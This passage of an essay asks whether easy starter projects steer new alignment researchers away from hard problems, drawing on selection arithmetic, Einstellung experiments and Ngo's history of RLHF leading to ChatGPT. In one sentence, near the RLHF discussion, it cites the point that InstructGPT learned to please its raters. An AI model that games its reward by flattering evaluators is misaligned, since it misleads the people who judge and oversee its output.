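| The problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption | A proof that it is impossible, or evidence that the assumption is true |
| An easier version will still bring useful progress | A plausible account of how the result would fit into a full solution |
| The work only has to help with near-term AI, which will then solve the hard problem | A way for people to check that AI's solution |
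| Nothing, because her friends already treat the work as useful | Friends who have seriously tried to find fault with it |

The story of Alice and Bob describes a selection effect, which doesn't require anyone to learn a bad habit. Alice may well be better prepared for a hard problem when she leaves than when she arrived. But Carol's flinch could be a habit, and small projects might strengthen it because they nearly always offer an obvious next step, so people get little practice at not having one. Wentworth doesn't make this argument. He describes the flinch as a tendency that newcomers usually have, and proposes recruiting people with more technical knowledge.

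There is little evidence that easy problems teach people to flinch from hard ones. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking. He points to the doubtful assumptions people made in Raymond Arnold's puzzle workshop, but nobody compared participants who had done small projects with those who hadn't. Wentworth also says that anyone argued out of one excuse will promptly find another. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any defence of easier work can count as an excuse.

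### What selection does without any learning

Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 equally able people start on easy ones. After each round of grants, funders renew 20% of the people on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones. These rates are invented, but with them the gap would grow quickly: after two rounds, 2 people on hard problems and 32 on easy ones would still have funding.

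| | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 32 | 94% |

Nobody in this example has become more timid or changed their mind about what matters. Yet someone who compared the newcomers with the people who had lasted two rounds could easily conclude that experience makes researchers avoid hard problems.

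How much the field loses depends on whom the funders drop. Suppose five of the original 50 could eventually have solved something important. If funders can recognise them early, all five may stay. If funders judge only by visible output, and these five have produced no more than the others, each has a 4% chance of lasting two rounds, and the chance that all five will be gone is about 82%.

Selection can also affect what later newcomers learn. If 100 people join every round, split evenly between hard and easy problems, the number who have survived at least one round will settle at about 200 on easy problems and 12 or 13 on hard ones. Most mentors will come from these survivors. A newcomer who learns taste by predicting a mentor's opinions could therefore learn to avoid hard problems, even if small projects themselves don't teach this.

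### Three jars of water

Psychologists have known for a long time that practice can make people worse at some problems. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes a 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins. He asked people to imagine three jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and to measure out exactly 100 units. They could fill and empty the jars as often as they liked, but always had to fill them completely. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

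127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

If the jars are A, B and C, the method is B − A − 2C. People solved several problems this way and then had to get 20 units using jars of 23, 49 and 3. The familiar method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units (A − C) is much simpler. In the figures usually quoted, 83% of people who had done the practice problems used the long method on the first two problems of this kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had not.

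Using a longer method than necessary does little harm, but Luchins also included a problem that the long method couldn't solve. *Mind the Trap*, a later study using the same task, gives an example with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. The long method gives 9, while 14 − 8 gives the right answer. *When Familiar Solutions Block Better Ones*, an anonymous online summary, reports that 64% of the people who had practised the long method failed Luchins's version, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

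Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. More practice seems to make it stronger. Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, and found that the more they had practiced, the less flexible they were on later problems, though Luchins had reported informally that extra practice made no difference.

The people in these experiments missed a solution that was easier than the one they used, whereas Carol turns away from a problem because it is harder. The jar experiments therefore support a slightly different worry, that small projects may make people slow to notice the hard part of a problem, rather than teach them to avoid it. Suppose a newcomer has fixed faults in five small models by training each on better examples. When the newcomer reads about ELK, better examples may be the first idea that comes to mind, and it may take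 a long time to ask whether any set of labels could distinguish a truthful reporter from one that imitates people.

### Chess players who stop looking

The effect also occurs in people with years of experience. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe showing chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a famous five-move sequence called smothered mate. The other took three moves but was much less familiar. Most players failed to find the shorter one, though they said they had seen the smothered mate and were looking for something faster.

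Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured the size of the effect in *Inflexibility of experts--reality or myth?* They compared chess positions that contained both solutions with positions where only the unfamiliar one worked. When the familiar solution was present, experts did only about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. That is 600 points on the chess rating scale, so a player rated 2,300 would solve the problem about as well as one rated 1,700. Under the rating formula, the stronger of those two would be expected to score about 97% in games against the other.

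The strongest players were the least affected. This counts against the idea that skill always narrows thinking, though these players may have been unusually flexible to begin with. A newcomer who has spent a year on small projects is nowhere near that level. They may know one method well enough to use it automatically, but lack the experience that helps a grandmaster look for alternatives.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked where players looked. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout the trial. Some experts gradually looked away and found the better move. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

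This suggests that people are most likely to stick with a method when it works fairly well. Beginners will have to try something else if a replication fails completely, but they may see no reason to if their project produces a respectable plot. Bob is in the second situation, since nothing he has done looks like a serious mistake.

### From an hour in the laboratory to a career

These experiments show that practice with one method can keep people from noticing a better one, at least for a short time. They don't show how long this lasts once people move on to other work. Researchers can sleep on a problem, read about other approaches and talk to colleagues who think the project is a mistake, all of which might weaken the effect. They also face pressures that people solving water-jar problems in a laboratory didn't, such as the risk of losing a grant by trying something that might not work.

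The experiments also tested people on problems very like the ones they had practised. If useful skills mostly stay with similar tasks, as the research on far transfer suggests, harmful habits should mostly stay there as well. It is therefore hard to argue both that small projects teach nothing useful for conceptual work and that they teach habits that ruin people for it. Both could be true if the habit of expecting quick results transfers much more widely than the skill of debugging a transformer, but nobody has measured that. The simpler objection, that small projects take time a newcomer could have spent on mathematics, doesn't depend on any habit transferring.

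### When it makes sense to search under the light

A later review of Wentworth's essay, apparently by Thomas Kwa, scores it −4. The reviewer says much of what the essay calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that the essay gets checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of MATS participants. The reviewer accepts that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem and that people at AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy.

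The joke about the drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight obscures the case for starting with tractable problems, because researchers, unlike the drunk, don't know where the keys are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the keys are under the light, where a search would find them 90% of the time, and a 70% chance that they are in the dark, where a search would find them 20% of the time. It is right to look under the light first, since a search has a 27% chance of success there and 14% in the dark. If that search fails, the chance that the keys are under the light falls to about 4%. The next search then has about a 19% chance of success in the dark and 4% under the light.

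A researcher who chooses an easy problem as a step toward a hard one may start with the same project as a researcher who chooses it only because it is easy. We can tell them apart only by what they do next. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved on from sparse autoencoders when its practical tests of them went badly. Bob's case is more difficult because his projects never clearly fail. He keeps getting results, but nobody is sure what a solution to the hard problem would look like.

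The same review repeats the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Expecting alignment to be different sets a very high standard. Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is poor, but replied that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao answered that this had been true of AI capabilities as well, where many academics disliked GPT-2 when it came out. Wentworth also said he didn't think the pressures in interpretability were too bad, and that the field might be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times longer than it seemed to have. So even on his view, a beginner's interpretability project doesn't necessarily lead away from the hard problems.

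Some researchers doubt that people need to aim at a hard problem. Another reviewer, who found the essay insightful, thinks people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste "if those are well-developed enough". That condition matters for newcomers, whose taste usually isn't well developed. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob also sees a lot of room for simply doing good research, and compares it to filling in blank patches on a map before choosing a route. Vaintrob would skip the most remote patches, and advises against trying to predict everything that will turn out to be useful. Curiosity has led to important results in other sciences, but we can't judge how often it works from those cases, because the successes are the ones we remember.

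Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected, although he helped to organise ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth cites as an example of people making progress. Oldenziel called blanket dismissals silly and described research on debate, Bob's subject, as vitally important. People who work on the hard problems Wentworth has in mind evidently don't all agree about which other problems are easy.

### Skills that carried over to ChatGPT

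In August 2026, Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, published *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment researchers helped to advance AI capabilities. He wrote it to hold the field to account rather than to study learning, but it describes people who applied skills from toy problems to the most capable models. In Ngo's view, the result was not what they had said they wanted.

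Around 2018, several researchers proposed ways to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check directly. Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving debate, and Jan Leike recursive reward modelling. But their engineering work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This work began with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments. A series of papers then applied RLHF to language models, ending with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on example answers.

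By 2021 OpenAI was also working on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, explaining that models might be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT seems to have inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

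Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, and then led work on Sparrow, a version of the same idea trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had thought this would be too easy to work. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

This is encouraging evidence that engineering skill transfers, since the researchers went from toy environments to products that hundreds of millions of people used. It is much less encouraging about the problem they set out to solve. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards supervising systems that people can't check, but Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. As Wentworth's model would predict, the part that got done was the part that offered quick, visible results.

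Christiano disagrees about how much RLHF mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo replies with the InstructGPT comparison, although Beth Barnes has pointed out that the comparison probably overstates RLHF's benefits, because the model had learned to please the raters. It is hard to say how much these researchers sped up AI progress, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. Ngo is also not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. For people who count a system as aligned if it reliably does what users ask, RLHF succeeded at alignment as well as capabilities.

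The history provides little evidence about whether easy problems cause avoidance. Ngo blames motivated reasoning, encouraged by money, prestige and a wish to have an impact, and admits joining OpenAI in large part for prestige and closeness to power. This reasoning resembles Carol's excuses, but the people involved included some of the most experienced researchers in the field. If Ngo is right about them, skipping beginner projects would not have protected them from it.

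Jan Kulveit's reply to Ngo gives a real example of Alice's problem. In early 2023 his research group, ACS, discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to think before answering. The group chose not to write about them and continued with theory. It then had trouble keeping people and getting funding. Kulveit attributes this to people getting almost no credit for steps they don't take. He also thinks most people in this position end up sincerely believing that the rewarded work is harmless or even helpful. If so, selection and habit partly overlap, because the threat of losing a grant can change what people believe as well as who stays.

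### What people have tried

The few remedies that have been tested are for water-jar problems. In 1950 Abraham and Edith Luchins wrote that attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had on the whole been quite ineffective, in a passage reproduced by Psychology Software Tools. They then tried giving people real jars and real water, which didn't help much either.

A later attempt was more successful. In one of its two experiments, *Mind the Trap* randomly assigned people who had never meditated to an eight-session mindfulness course or a waiting list. Those who took the course were less likely to persist with the long method. The people on the waiting list were not given an alternative activity, so part of the difference may come from expectations. The experiment also did not test whether meditators choose better research problems.

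For research itself, there is only advice. Ngo suggests that people state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, then admit when events have disproved those beliefs or say that their reasons have changed. Wentworth tries to notice when he is drawn to something for its status, and treats it as a trap. He thinks this should be teachable, but that in practice people seem to have to learn it the hard way.

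Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends a time limit on open-ended exploration. This would help a researcher who keeps polishing a method without asking what it is for, but it would make Alice give up on ELK even sooner. Before starting a small project, a newcomer could instead write down the hard part it leaves out, then spend ten hours on that part after the project, even if they make no progress. This would give them some practice at working without an obvious next step and help them remember that the easier problem was a substitute.

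None of this would help Alice keep her funding, but longer grants with less frequent renewal decisions could. In the earlier example, if funders made a single decision after two rounds, at the same renewal rates, ten people would be left working on hard problems instead of two. However, funders would also pay people who are making no progress for twice as long.
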